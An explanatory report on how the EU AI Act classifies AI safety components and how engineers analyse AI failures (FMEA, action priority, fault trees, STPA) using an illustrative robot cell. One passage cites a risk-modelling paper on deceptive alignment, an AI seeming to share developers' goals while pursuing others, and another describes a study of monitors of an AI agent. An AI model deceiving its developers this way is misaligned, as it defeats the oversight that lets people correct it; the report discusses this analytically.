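Manufacturers may find it hard to avoid the notified body. Under the amended Article 43, makers of most Annex I products that remain directly under the Act can use standards-based self-assessment only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management. The maker of an AI-controlled gas appliance could not rely on that standard alone to show, for example, that the model is accurate and robust.

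### Critical infrastructure and Annex III

Annex III lists uses instead of products. The most relevant here is AI as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the networks that supply electricity, heating, gas and water.

The draft guidelines narrow this category by also requiring the deployer to be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU directive, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same AI system can therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. The deployer does not have to tell its supplier that it has this status, but it can demand a compliant product in its purchasing documents.

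The AI must also protect the infrastructure directly. McCann FitzGerald lists these examples from the draft:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Offers insights into traffic flow without changing anything |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies while monitoring grid stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasts demand while other systems handle safety |
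| Data centres | Controls fire alarms | Predicts network load |

A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is also outside the category if the existing safety systems work independently of it. The hydrogen-leak display discussed earlier would probably be outside the category too, even if its operator were a critical entity, because the conventional shutdown does not depend on the display.

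The draft also excludes heating-plant patrol robots that can detect problems but cannot intervene. This exclusion is less convincing because if staff rely on the robot and stop making their own rounds, a leak it misses could go unnoticed for longer. A provider that wants to avoid high-risk classification also has a reason to sell a system that only detects problems, even where one that closes a valve would be safer.

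### What changed in July 2026

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, largely because standards and national authorities were not ready. They also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I.

For products in Section A, such as medical devices, gas appliances and lifts, the Act's duties apply directly. For products in Section B, such as machinery, cars and aircraft, only a few of its articles apply. One is Article 6(1), so AI in a machine can still be high-risk, but its requirements have to come from machinery law. Of the four draft examples, the Act's duties are now likely to apply directly only to the gas appliance's optimiser. Lane assistance comes under vehicle law, a crop sprayer would normally come under machinery or agricultural vehicle law, and the heating scheduler is not a safety component.

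| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for products in Annex I, Section A |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

The Machinery Regulation already sets some rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour and varying degrees of autonomy. These systems must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

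The European Union has instructed the Commission to add rules for high-risk AI that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and robustness. The rules must also reflect the Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until suitable machinery standards exist, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that it meets the AI requirements.

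The list leaves out Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties, such as choosing competent overseers. The instruction therefore does not require the Commission to create equivalent duties for a factory that uses AI in a machine. Workplace safety law still applies to the factory, but it may contain little about how to supervise a trained model.

The Act also lets a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. A significant design change ends this exemption. This gives providers a reason to release a product early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would improve safety. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

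### Applying the test to the robot cell

The illustrative cell easily passes the first step, because one of the European Commission's examples of a safety component is a computer vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop or a lower speed to prevent injury. The camera model also meets the consequence ground, because no other device stops the arm if the model misses someone.

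The second step depends on a list in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. For products in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body. Part A includes machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. For products in Part B, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. The draft guidelines treat products in both parts as meeting the AI Act's second condition.

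If a supplier sells the camera system separately as a protective device, it belongs at least in Part B and is therefore high-risk. Self-assessment may not be available in practice, because ISO 13849 permits AI in safety functions but contains no requirements for it.

If the robot builder trains its own model and installs it in the cell, the result depends on what "self-evolving" means. A model that continues to learn in the factory fits the phrase. A model that the builder trains once and then freezes fits it less well, since its behaviour no longer changes. But a frozen network is just as hard to inspect, and its rules still came from data. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a careful builder would plan for outside assessment.

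If the builder adds the light curtain from the earlier example, the camera model only warns people who come near. The model is probably not a safety component if its stated purpose is to reduce interruptions and the curtain stops the arm even when the warning fails. If the builder instead advertises the warning as protection for workers, that purpose makes the model a safety component, even though the software and the risk are the same.

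### How far probability and exposure count

Probability has no explicit role in the purpose ground. A system intended to prevent injury is a safety component whether people enter the danger zone every hour or once a year. Shortening the visits to the robot cell can lower its PL but does not change the system's legal category.

Probability has a limited role under the consequence ground. The European Commission writes that a failure must be more than "a theoretical possibility" and must endanger people or property in the context of the product. It excludes most smart home appliances partly because their failure is unlikely to endanger anyone. It also refers to the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The Commission gives no figure for how probable the harm must be.

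The draft also varies the wording of the test, referring in some places to a failure that "could" endanger people and in others to one that "would". "Could" sets a much lower bar, because almost any moving machine could hurt someone after an unusual chain of events. Article 6(1b) uses "would". The most natural way to apply it is to assume that the failure has happened and then judge whether it endangers people. The AI's failure rate then matters little, but how often people are nearby may still matter.

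Like the legal test, an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) starts from an assumed malfunction, regardless of how often it occurs. But low exposure and high controllability then lower the ASIL by fixed steps, and the legal test has nothing comparable. Under the draft, the possibility that someone is near the crop sprayer is enough to meet the test, even though fields are empty most of the time. The draft also does not explicitly count a driver's ability to steer back in favour of the maker of lane assistance.

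Exposure and probability have more influence on the second condition, but at an earlier stage, when legislators consider how dangerous and complex each type of product is to decide which ones need outside assessment. An individual manufacturer cannot reopen that decision by showing that people rarely come near its machine.

### Threshold or scale

The main advantage of a single threshold is that a manufacturer can often tell from the product type and the AI's purpose whether the duties will apply, before it has any failure data. A scale with several grades has more boundaries to argue about. In the pod experiment described earlier, groups of specialists graded the same collision anywhere from QM to ASIL C. A single threshold also spares the maker of a heating scheduler a long analysis that would end in the lowest grade.

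A threshold that gives little weight to exposure also helps with trained models, since a deadly hazard is less likely to go unexamined just because the situation is rare, as can happen under ISO 26262.

The drawback is that the duties do not increase in proportion to the risk. At the upper limits of their ranges, a SIL 1 function may fail dangerously 1,000 times as often as a SIL 4 function, but if both use AI and meet the legal test, the law treats both as high-risk. Near the threshold, a small difference can determine whether a provider has the full set of duties or almost none. Krisper estimates that moving from ASIL D to ASIL C still leaves about half the development effort, so the incentive to argue for the lower category is greater at the legal threshold.

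The threshold is also less certain than its defenders suggest. The robot builder has to interpret "self-evolving", the gas appliance maker has to judge whether a valve is reliable enough, and a supplier to a water company may not know whether its customer is a critical entity. An engineering scale would help with judging the valve, but it would not settle the other two questions.

The two approaches work best together, with a threshold to decide who must comply and a scale to decide how much evidence they need. The Act leaves some room for this. Human oversight must match the risk, and providers can include the AI in the risk management they already carry out under product law. Machinery law is a good place to link evidence to a scale explicitly, because manufacturers already use performance levels. If the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements into machinery law without such a link,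 the rules themselves will give a manufacturer no reason to test a PL e stop function more thoroughly than a PL b one.

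## Finding and scoring the ways an AI system can fail

A performance level or a high-risk classification determines how much care a system needs, but doesn't identify what could go wrong inside it. Engineers most often look for these possible failures by filling in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) traces the method to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and makers of medical products use it too.

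### An FMEA for the robot cell

People from several departments fill in the table together, because the person who trained the model may not know how long the arm takes to stop. The layout varies between companies. This one has eight columns, turned on their side here, with two entries for the illustrative robot cell:

| Column | What the team writes | Person missed in low light | Correct detection arrives too late |
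|---|---|---|---|
| Function | What the part has to do | Report every person in the area | Report a person in time for the arm to stop within 0.5 seconds |
| Failure mode | How the part fails to do it | The output is "no person" while someone is there | The output is "person", but half a second late |
| Cause | Why this happens | Few dark images in the training data | Another program slows the processor |
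| Local effect | What happens in the machine | The arm gets no stop signal | The arm stops after one second |
| Effect on people | The possible injury | A crushed hand or skull | The same, because the person has walked 1.6 metres instead of 0.8 |
| Present controls | Existing measures against the cause | Ceiling lamps | A speed test before delivery |
| Detection | How anyone would notice | No alarm, because the output looks like that for an empty cell | No alarm, because the controller does not check the age of the image |
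| Action | What to change, and who does it | Stop the arm below a set brightness | Time-stamp each image and stop the arm if a result is too old |

Both failures can cause the same injury, but they need different remedies. More dark images would not fix a slow processor. A test that measures only accuracy would count the late detection as correct, so a team that relied on such tests would miss the timing problem.

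What counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the part under analysis. In *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) reproduce a car industry example about an electric window motor. The holder for the motor's carbon brushes bends (cause), the motor's switching system connects the wrong coils (failure mode), and the motor turns too slowly and weakly (effect). For the supplier of the brush holder, the bending is the failure mode and needs a cause of its own. Similarly, the engineers who analyse the robot cell's model treat a shortage of dark images as a cause, while the team that collects the images treats it as a failure mode.

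### A catalogue of AI failure modes

A team that starts with an empty table may write down only the failures it remembers, so a ready-made list helps. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification list incorrect outputs (false positives and false negatives), loss of function, unstable or drifting performance, late outputs, and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions.

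The Commission wrote this list for a legal test, and some of its entries overlap. A misclassification is also an incorrect output, and drift shows up as a change in how often incorrect outputs occur. The list has no separate entries for two other problems that matter for safety. One is confidence that the model's accuracy does not justify, and the other is use outside the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. With these two added and the overlapping entry removed, the list looks like this for the illustrative cell:

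| Failure mode | Example in the robot cell | A way to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | The model misses a crouching worker | A separate sensor, such as a light curtain |
| False positive | The model takes a hanging jacket for a person, and the arm stops | Workers see the needless stop |
| Lost output | The program crashes | The controller expects a regular signal and stops the arm without it |
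| Late output | The result refers to an image from half a second ago | A time stamp on each image |
| Drift | The lens slowly clouds over, and the model misses more people | A monthly test with the same dummy |
| Unjustified confidence | The model gives "no person" 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time | A comparison of confidence and accuracy on labelled images |
| Use outside the operating domain | The factory moves the cell to a darker hall | A light sensor |

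Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) offer a longer catalogue, AI-FMEA, in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. It lists twelve failure modes across four levels and gives typical causes, warning signs and controls for each mode. Level 1 covers technical components, such as the model and its data. Level 2 covers failures in the working loop of an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out actions), such as skipping a check or relying on outdated memory. Level 3 covers actions the agent has no permission to take. Level 4 covers networks of agents and how people govern them.

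AI-FMEA includes overconfidence and lists high-confidence errors as its warning sign. It also includes invented information and unsound reasoning, which matter for an assistant that tells a technician how to repair a machine. However, its main table has no separate row for late outputs or missed detections. Latency appears only in a list of level 1 mechanisms, and timeouts appear only as a cause of tool failures. A team building a person detector could therefore work through all twelve rows and still overlook the slow processor. The table also has no ratings, so it is a checklist for starting an FMEA.

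ISO's PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, starts from root causes and traces them to errors. It classifies errors by their impact on safety and separates malfunctions from functional insufficiencies. In the robot cell, a wrong "no person" output can come from a damaged memory chip, which is a malfunction, or from a lack of dark images in the training data, which is an insufficiency. The output is the same in both cases, but replacing the chip fixes only the malfunction. It seems best to list failure modes by output, much as the Commission does, and to use ISO's distinction in the cause column.

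Even a precisely described failure mode is of little use for judging harm unless the situation is also known. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses three objects that perception software missed in a recorded street scene. One was the vehicle ahead in the same lane, missed for 38 frames. Avoiding it by braking alone would have required a deceleration of at least 10 metres per second squared, roughly the limit of a car's brakes, but a gentle lane change would have been enough. The other two objects were on the opposite side of the road and were counted as collision risks only because the collision check ignored lanes.

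The duration of an error also affects its score. In the same scene, a false detection that lasted 24 frames and caused moderate braking got a worse score than two others that caused much harder braking for three frames. A row that reads "misses a vehicle" or "brakes for nothing" is therefore too vague to rate. It should also give the object's location and how long the error lasts.

A failure in one component can cause a different failure in another. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which attacks hid the vehicle ahead from the perception software for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average. The cars collided in 27.3% of runs. An engineer who looked only at the perception software would record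 a brief false negative and might rate it as minor because the software soon detected the vehicle again.

### ML FMEA and the development pipeline

The failure modes above are those of a finished model, but many of their causes arise during development. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), published through the engineering society SAE International, adapts the version of FMEA that factories use for production processes. It treats the model as the product of an 11-step process, on the theory that a sound process produces a sound model. ISO/IEC reserve this kind of FMEA for offline training, but their technical report gives little guidance on how to do it.

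The first five steps deal with data: developers request, collect, ingest, validate and preprocess it. They then train, tune and analyse the model. Finally, they deploy it, validate it and study feedback from its use. For each step, Schmitt and colleagues list possible failures and remedies, including these:

| Step | Possible failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | Slow requests leave the model with data from the wrong season | State the required season, place, time of day and weather |
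| Validate data | A dirty sensor distorts the data | Compare its readings with an earlier baseline |
| Deploy the model | Performance gets worse and nobody notices | Log predictions and set alerts |
| Validate the model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent test set |

In the robot cell, the team could use these steps to trace why the system missed a person in low light. Perhaps nobody requested night-time images, or the validation software discarded dark images as corrupt. The people who labelled the images may have failed to see a person in the shadows. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a row that only reads "improve the training data" would not distinguish them. One of the paper's contributors makes the same point about labelling errors in Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025).

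Schmitt and colleagues also provide a free template with the rows already filled in. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help teams think of further failures. But some of the suggested remedies don't fit. For the choice of an unsuitable algorithm, the paper recommends tuning the model's settings, which cannot turn the wrong type of model into the right one. For badly scaled data, it recommends software that creates new input features automatically. At the virtual event, the lead author gave better advice on choosing an algorithm, which was to train several suitable models and compare them. A team should therefore treat the template as a set of prompts and check every remedy.

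The 2025 paper did not apply the method to a real model. It lists a proof of concept as future work, and its authors called the paper "really conceptual" at the event in June 2025. They also stressed that the method does not replace a formal hazard analysis, which has to come first. The severity ratings come from the FMEA of the larger system.

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reports applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. It adds a step at the start for defining the problem and analysing hazards, and another for building the "ground truth" (the correct answers used in training) or the reward signals. The original eleven steps had no separate step for labelling, where the robot cell's missing person could have originated. The follow-up also introduces rating criteria specific to machine learning, because the usual ones proved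 ambiguous.

Its abstract lists improvements to the method, example applications and links to five standards, but no comparison with teams that worked without ML FMEA. This evidence shows that engineers can use the method on real projects. It does not yet show that the resulting models fail less often, although the abstract calls the method "proven".

The model in use needs its own FMEA in addition to the pipeline analysis. *FMEA-Based Safety Analysis of Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Pandya, Siddalingaswamy and Singh, 2025) examines software that estimates distances using a single camera. It covers only one four-way intersection in daylight. This makes the situation specific enough to rate, but a manufacturer would need further analyses for darkness, rain and other types of road.

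### Risk priority numbers

An FMEA can have hundreds of rows, so the team has to decide which to work on first. The traditional method is the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

S is the severity of the effect, O is how often the cause or failure occurs, and D is how hard it is to detect. Each is rated from 1 to 10, so the RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000. A detection rating of 10 means that detection is least likely, which is easy to misread. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes the scale in reverse, which would give the highest priority to the failures that are easiest to catch.

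Suppose the model can miss a person in low light, and the team rates this failure 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which gives an RPN of 320. The team then installs better lamps and a light sensor that stops the arm in the dark. Occurrence and detection both fall to 2, and the RPN falls to 40. Severity stays at 10, because the arm can still kill anyone the model misses. Another row describes a needless stop that makes the arm drop a part and bruise a worker. All three of its ratings are 4, so its RPN is 64.

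Based on the RPN scores, the team should now work on the bruises from needless stops, but doing so could make the deadly failure more likely. The easiest way to reduce these stops is to make the model report a person only when it is more confident, but then it will miss more people.

The RPN is misleading because it gives all three ratings equal weight, so a failure that could kill someone can still score low if it is easy to detect. Multiplying the ratings is also unsound because they are only ranks, an objection Krisper makes to other risk scores. For example, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale that runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, and a scale for the probability of a failure going undetected that runs from below 1 in 10,000 to above 1 in 5. The ends of these scales differ by factors of more than 500 and 2,000,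 but the RPN treats each difference as a factor of ten.

The car industry knew about this problem for years. A manual from its North American trade group, AIAG (2008), suggested against using the RPN as the main measure of risk. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older approach also required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. Some customers still set an RPN threshold above which suppliers had to act. With a threshold of 100, suppliers would not have to act on either the deadly failure at 40 or the bruise at 64.

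### Action priority

In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart VDA replaced the RPN in a joint handbook. *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment* (Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) describes the handbook's seven steps: planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. In the risk analysis, the team still rates severity, occurrence and detection, but instead of multiplying the ratings, it looks up their combination in a table that gives severity the most weight and detection the least.

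The result is an action priority of High, Medium or Low. For High, the team must either improve the design or process, or record a strong justification for leaving it alone. For Medium, it should do one of the two, and for Low it may leave things as they are. Barsalou gives these examples:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
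| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 | High |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 40 | Low |

The tables correctly separate the first two rows, which have the same RPN even though one failure threatens lives while customers would hardly notice the other.

Barsalou also simulated 10,000 random combinations of ratings to see how the workload would change. Acting on every High and Medium rating required about as many improvements as using an RPN threshold of 100, while acting only on High ratings required fewer. Real ratings are not random, so a company's results could differ, but the simulation suggests that the tables mainly help people choose better which failures to work on.

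The 2021 revision of SAE's FMEA standard, J1739, also includes action priority, and companies may use either method under it. The revision adds a supplementary analysis for monitoring and system response, with ratings for frequency and monitoring (SAE International, 2021). This is useful for AI because "detection" can mean testing before delivery or monitoring during operation. A test may reveal that the model performs badly in the dark, and a light sensor may stop the arm when the cell gets dark. The test alone doesn't protect a worker who walks in after a lamp fails.

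A grave failure can still get a Low action priority if its occurrence rating is low, as the last example in the table shows. The tables therefore may not raise the priority of the missed-person failure, which is rated 10 for severity and 2 for both occurrence and detection. An occurrence rating of 2 is often a guess for a trained model in a rare situation, whereas for a relay it can be based on years of failure records.

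*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an extreme example: deceptive alignment, in which an AI system seems to share its developers' goals but pursues others. It rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as "low but non-zero" and detection as extremely unlikely. No failure record supports such an occurrence rating. For any failure that could kill, it is safer to keep the older rule, which requires a decision whatever the other ratings are, and to accept a low occurrence rating only if tests in the relevant conditions support it.

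### Harm when every part works as specified

FMEA deals with one failure at a time. Khlaaf objects that it targets defects in components and so excludes problems that emerge from the system as a whole. Younus and colleagues report that it often misses unexpected interactions between components, especially where the work of different engineering disciplines meets.

Suppose the illustrative cell's controller stops the arm only after three images in a row show a person, to prevent needless stops. In good light, the camera takes an image every 0.05 seconds, so three images take 0.15 seconds. The model takes another 0.1 seconds and the brakes 0.25 seconds, so the arm stops after 0.5 seconds, as planned. In dim light, the camera lengthens its exposure and takes an image only every 0.2 seconds, exactly as described in its manual. Three images now take 0.6 seconds, so the arm stops after 0.95 seconds,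 by which time the person has walked 1.52 metres instead of 0.8.

The camera, model, controller and brakes all work as specified. A well-prepared team could still record the problem as a late output, but the camera engineer may not know about the three-image rule, and the controller engineer may not know that the camera slows down.

In Pan and colleagues' example of the advisory route, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. Each part works roughly as its designers intended, but the technician services the machine incorrectly.

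Defects in the connections between parts can also hide ordinary errors. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, planted errors in synthetic accounting documents and gave them to an AI agent with known integration defects. Over 220 runs, their monitors could not distinguish cases with planted errors from clean ones, but a separate check of the system's structure found the same integration gap every time. This result comes from only one early-stage agent, but it is a good reason to test the connections before trusting failure rates for individual parts.

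### Fault trees

In a fault tree, engineers start with the harmful event and work backwards to its causes. They join the causes with OR gates, where one cause is enough, and AND gates, where several must occur together. The tree shows combinations of causes that would not appear in separate FMEA rows.

In the robot cell, suppose that the model misses a person on one entry in 1,000 and detects them too late on one in 5,000. Either is enough for the arm to keep moving too long, so an OR gate joins them. The probabilities are small and the two events exclude each other, so the engineer can add them:

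0.001 + 0.0002 = 0.0012

If the builder adds a light curtain that fails on one entry in 10,000, both systems have to fail. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities if the failures are independent:

0.0012 × 0.0001 = 0.00000012

This is about one entry in eight million. But if technicians sometimes leave both systems in maintenance mode, and this affects one entry in 100,000, that shared cause bypasses the AND gate and raises the total to about one in 100,000, more than 80 times as high. An engineer who draws the tree may notice that the curtain adds far less protection than they would expect from the multiplication.

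*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows how a trained model can fit into a fault tree. Its example is an emergency braking system with a proximity alert that depends on a model recognising a sign. The tree divides the model's malfunction into false detections and missed signs, both treated as insufficient performance, and random hardware failures are a separate event. The separation is useful because engineers estimate the two kinds of failure from different evidence, such as image tests for the model and reliability data for the hardware.

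A fault tree still contains only the causes its builders think of. It also does not easily represent the slow stop in dim light, in which no part fails.

### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) is a newer method for finding unsafe interactions. Engineers first define the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback they receive. Next, they work out when each command would be unsafe and look for scenarios that could lead to those unsafe commands.

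A command can be unsafe in four ways, here with examples from the illustrative cell:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The controller sends no stop command while a person is within reach |
| It is given when it creates a hazard | The controller restarts the arm while a worker crouches out of view |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The stop command comes after the person has reached the arm |
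| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The controller cancels the stop when a worker steps behind a pallet |

For the late stop command, the engineers would follow the loop from the camera through the model to the controller and look for anything that could delay the command. They would have a good chance of finding the slow camera and the three-image rule, because STPA doesn't require them to assume that a part has failed. They would then write a requirement for the whole loop, such as that the arm must stop within 0.5 seconds in any permitted light. STPA doesn't produce a failure probability, so engineers may still need a fault tree to check a numerical target. ISO includes a worked STPA example in an annex to PAS 8800.

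*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) comes closest to a direct comparison of FMEA and STPA. It applied both to a text-to-image product, using interviews with experts and workshops with artists. It examined three parts of the development pipeline and noted that the choice of scope can drastically change the results. The same researcher led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. The product also takes no physical actions. The study shows that teams can use both methods on the same AI product, but it is weak evidence about which one finds more physical hazards.

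Until better comparisons exist, teams can choose methods based on what each does well. For the robot cell, a team could use STPA to find unsafe commands, FMEA to examine the parts involved, and a fault tree to calculate how much protection the light curtain adds.

### Whether the list can ever be complete

All three methods depend on people thinking of what could go wrong. Critics object that nobody can do this for a trained model, because it can fail on inputs no one has imagined. Khlaaf rejects FMEA for machine learning partly because of the models' scale, complexity and unpredictable behaviour. Younus and colleagues add that FMEA becomes speculative for any new technology without a record of past failures. The ML FMEA team largely accepts this, and one member said at Torc's event that the method was no "silver bullet" for unknown failures.

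The best reply distinguishes causes from failure modes. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that machine learning brings new kinds of fault, for example in the training set or network structure, but no new failure modes. Most software failures, whether the software is programmed or trained, are incorrect outputs for a given input. The robot cell's model can output "person" or "no person", on time or late, or it can output nothing. A team can list every way these outputs can be wrong without knowing all the causes. It can then add safeguards that work whatever the cause, such as a light curtain for missed people and a time limit for late results.

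This reply works well for a detector with two possible outputs, but it does not justify the paper's further conclusion that analysing a trained component's failures is no different. To rate how often the model misses people, engineers need to know which conditions cause the misses, and that list is never complete. The reply is also much weaker for a system that writes free text. A repair assistant can give wrong advice in countless ways, and a row labelled "incorrect instruction" would cover everything from a harmless typing error to telling a technician to open a pressurised pipe.

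Developers can reduce the number of failures they have to look for by restricting what the system does. Khlaaf recommends defining the operating domain before assessing risk, because a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess. The repair assistant could select from approved procedures instead of writing its own. The robot cell's builder could specify a minimum brightness and stop the arm below it. The team would not have to predict everything the model might do in dimmer light, but it would have to make sure the light sensor works.

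Engineers also have to expand the table as they learn more. PAS 8800 provides for safety analysis based on test results, so they can add a row for a failure found in testing. Companies often neglect these updates, and Younus and colleagues report that many treat FMEA as a compliance exercise. An outdated table is especially misleading after developers retrain the model.

Before the team has identified any weakness in the model, it can add a useful row for "wrong output, cause unknown" and check whether anything else would prevent the injury. In the original robot cell nothing would, because no other device stops the arm.

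## What the failure record must contain and who receives it

A worker who enters the example robot cell never sees the FMEA table, and the factory that buys the cell may not see it either. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to pass on parts of this information in several documents, each for different readers. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

### Four duties under the AI Act

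The main duties are in Articles 9, 11, 12 and 13. The table follows the wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the law:

| Duty | Facts about failure it demands | What it leaves open | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Known and foreseeable risks, the measures against them and the risk that remains | The method, the scale and the acceptable level of risk | The provider's own staff |
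| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical file | Limitations, unintended outcomes, sources of risk, test reports and changes | How precisely to describe each failure | Authorities and notified bodies |
| Article 13, instructions for use | Expected accuracy, and circumstances that can lower it or create a risk | How often the system fails in each circumstance | The deployer |
| Article 12, logs | Events that help to identify risky situations and monitor the system | Which events to record, for most systems | The provider and deployer, and authorities on request |

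Article 9 requires risk management to continue for as long as the system is in use. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and include what it learns after sale. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so it can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. But the remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable", and the article gives no scale for that judgement. A robot builder could use performance levels, while a provider in an industry without such a scale has to invent its own.

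The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. A provider can usually at least warn people about a weakness it knows of, so this limit should rarely exclude a known failure mode, even one that nobody can fix.

The provider must write the technical file before sale, keep it up to date and hold it for authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, including the system's version, any pre-trained models from other companies, the reasons for choosing the performance metrics, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

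Annex IV asks for "foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risks" and does not use the term "failure mode", so a provider might write only that the robot cell's model "may miss people in unusual postures". A notified body could not tell from this which postures matter or how often the model fails. Guidance may not encourage much more detail. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has about 13 pages on the system's elements and development but less than one on undesired results and sources of risk.

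The instructions for use have a similar gap. In an earlier example, the robot cell's model missed one upright person in 10,000 and one crouching person in 100, or about six people in 10,000 overall. The builder could correctly give a detection rate of 99.94% and add that crouching lowers it, without telling the factory that the rate for crouching workers is only 99%. Article 13 requires performance figures for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", and it does not mention figures for specific conditions.

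The instructions go to the factory, as the deployer, and not to its workers. Under Article 26, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives that it will use a high-risk system. The article does not explicitly require the employer to tell them how the system can fail, although workplace safety law may.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so the builder of a robot cell has to decide what to log. If the log contains only the model's outputs, a missed person and an empty cell both appear as "no person". A useful log would also record the time, the brightness, the model version and the state of any other sensor that could contradict the model.

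Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short to reveal a pattern in rare failures. In that time, a cell with one shift per working day has about 130 shifts and 2,600 entries, and a model that misses one person in 1,000 would miss only two or three. A factory that deletes its logs after six months also can't compare its records from one winter, when the light is poor, with those from the next.

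### When a general model becomes safety equipment

The duties above assume that the provider knows the system well, which is often untrue when a company builds someone else's AI into its product. Suppose a firm sells an AI system that counts shoppers in camera images, and a lift maker uses it to hold the doors open while someone stands between them. Missing one small child in 200 barely affects a shop's count, but in the lift it can cause the doors to close on a child.

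If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the lift maker becomes its provider under Article 25(1). A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it still knows the most about the model.

Article 25(2) therefore requires the first provider to cooperate with the new one. In July 2026 the European Union added a list of what this includes, where relevant:

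- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The amendments also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The word "known" limits the duty. If the shop-counting firm has discovered that its system often misses small children, it must report this, but the article does not explicitly require it to run new tests for lifts. The lift maker still has to measure the failure rate in a lift doorway, and the disclosure mainly helps it decide what to test first.

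The first provider can avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that knows of serious weaknesses therefore has the strongest reason to exclude such uses and keep the details to itself. The exclusion is still a useful warning. A lift maker that ignored it would have to find the weaknesses without help, so a careful one would choose another supplier.

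It is uncertain how clear the exclusion must be, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Its draft guidelines on classification already require a provider to describe limits on use concretely and consistently in all its materials. Under that draft, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, foreseeable high-risk uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion that the provider's advertising contradicts would probably fail under Article 25 too.

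The gap is larger for the robot cell, because Article 25 does not apply directly to AI in machinery. Machinery law will have to reflect the duties in Articles 9, 11, 12 and 13, but the European Union's instructions to the Commission omit Article 25. A robot builder that buys a general vision model may therefore have to document the model's failure modes without a matching right to learn them from the supplier. Unless the Commission goes beyond its instructions, the builder can get that right only by contract.

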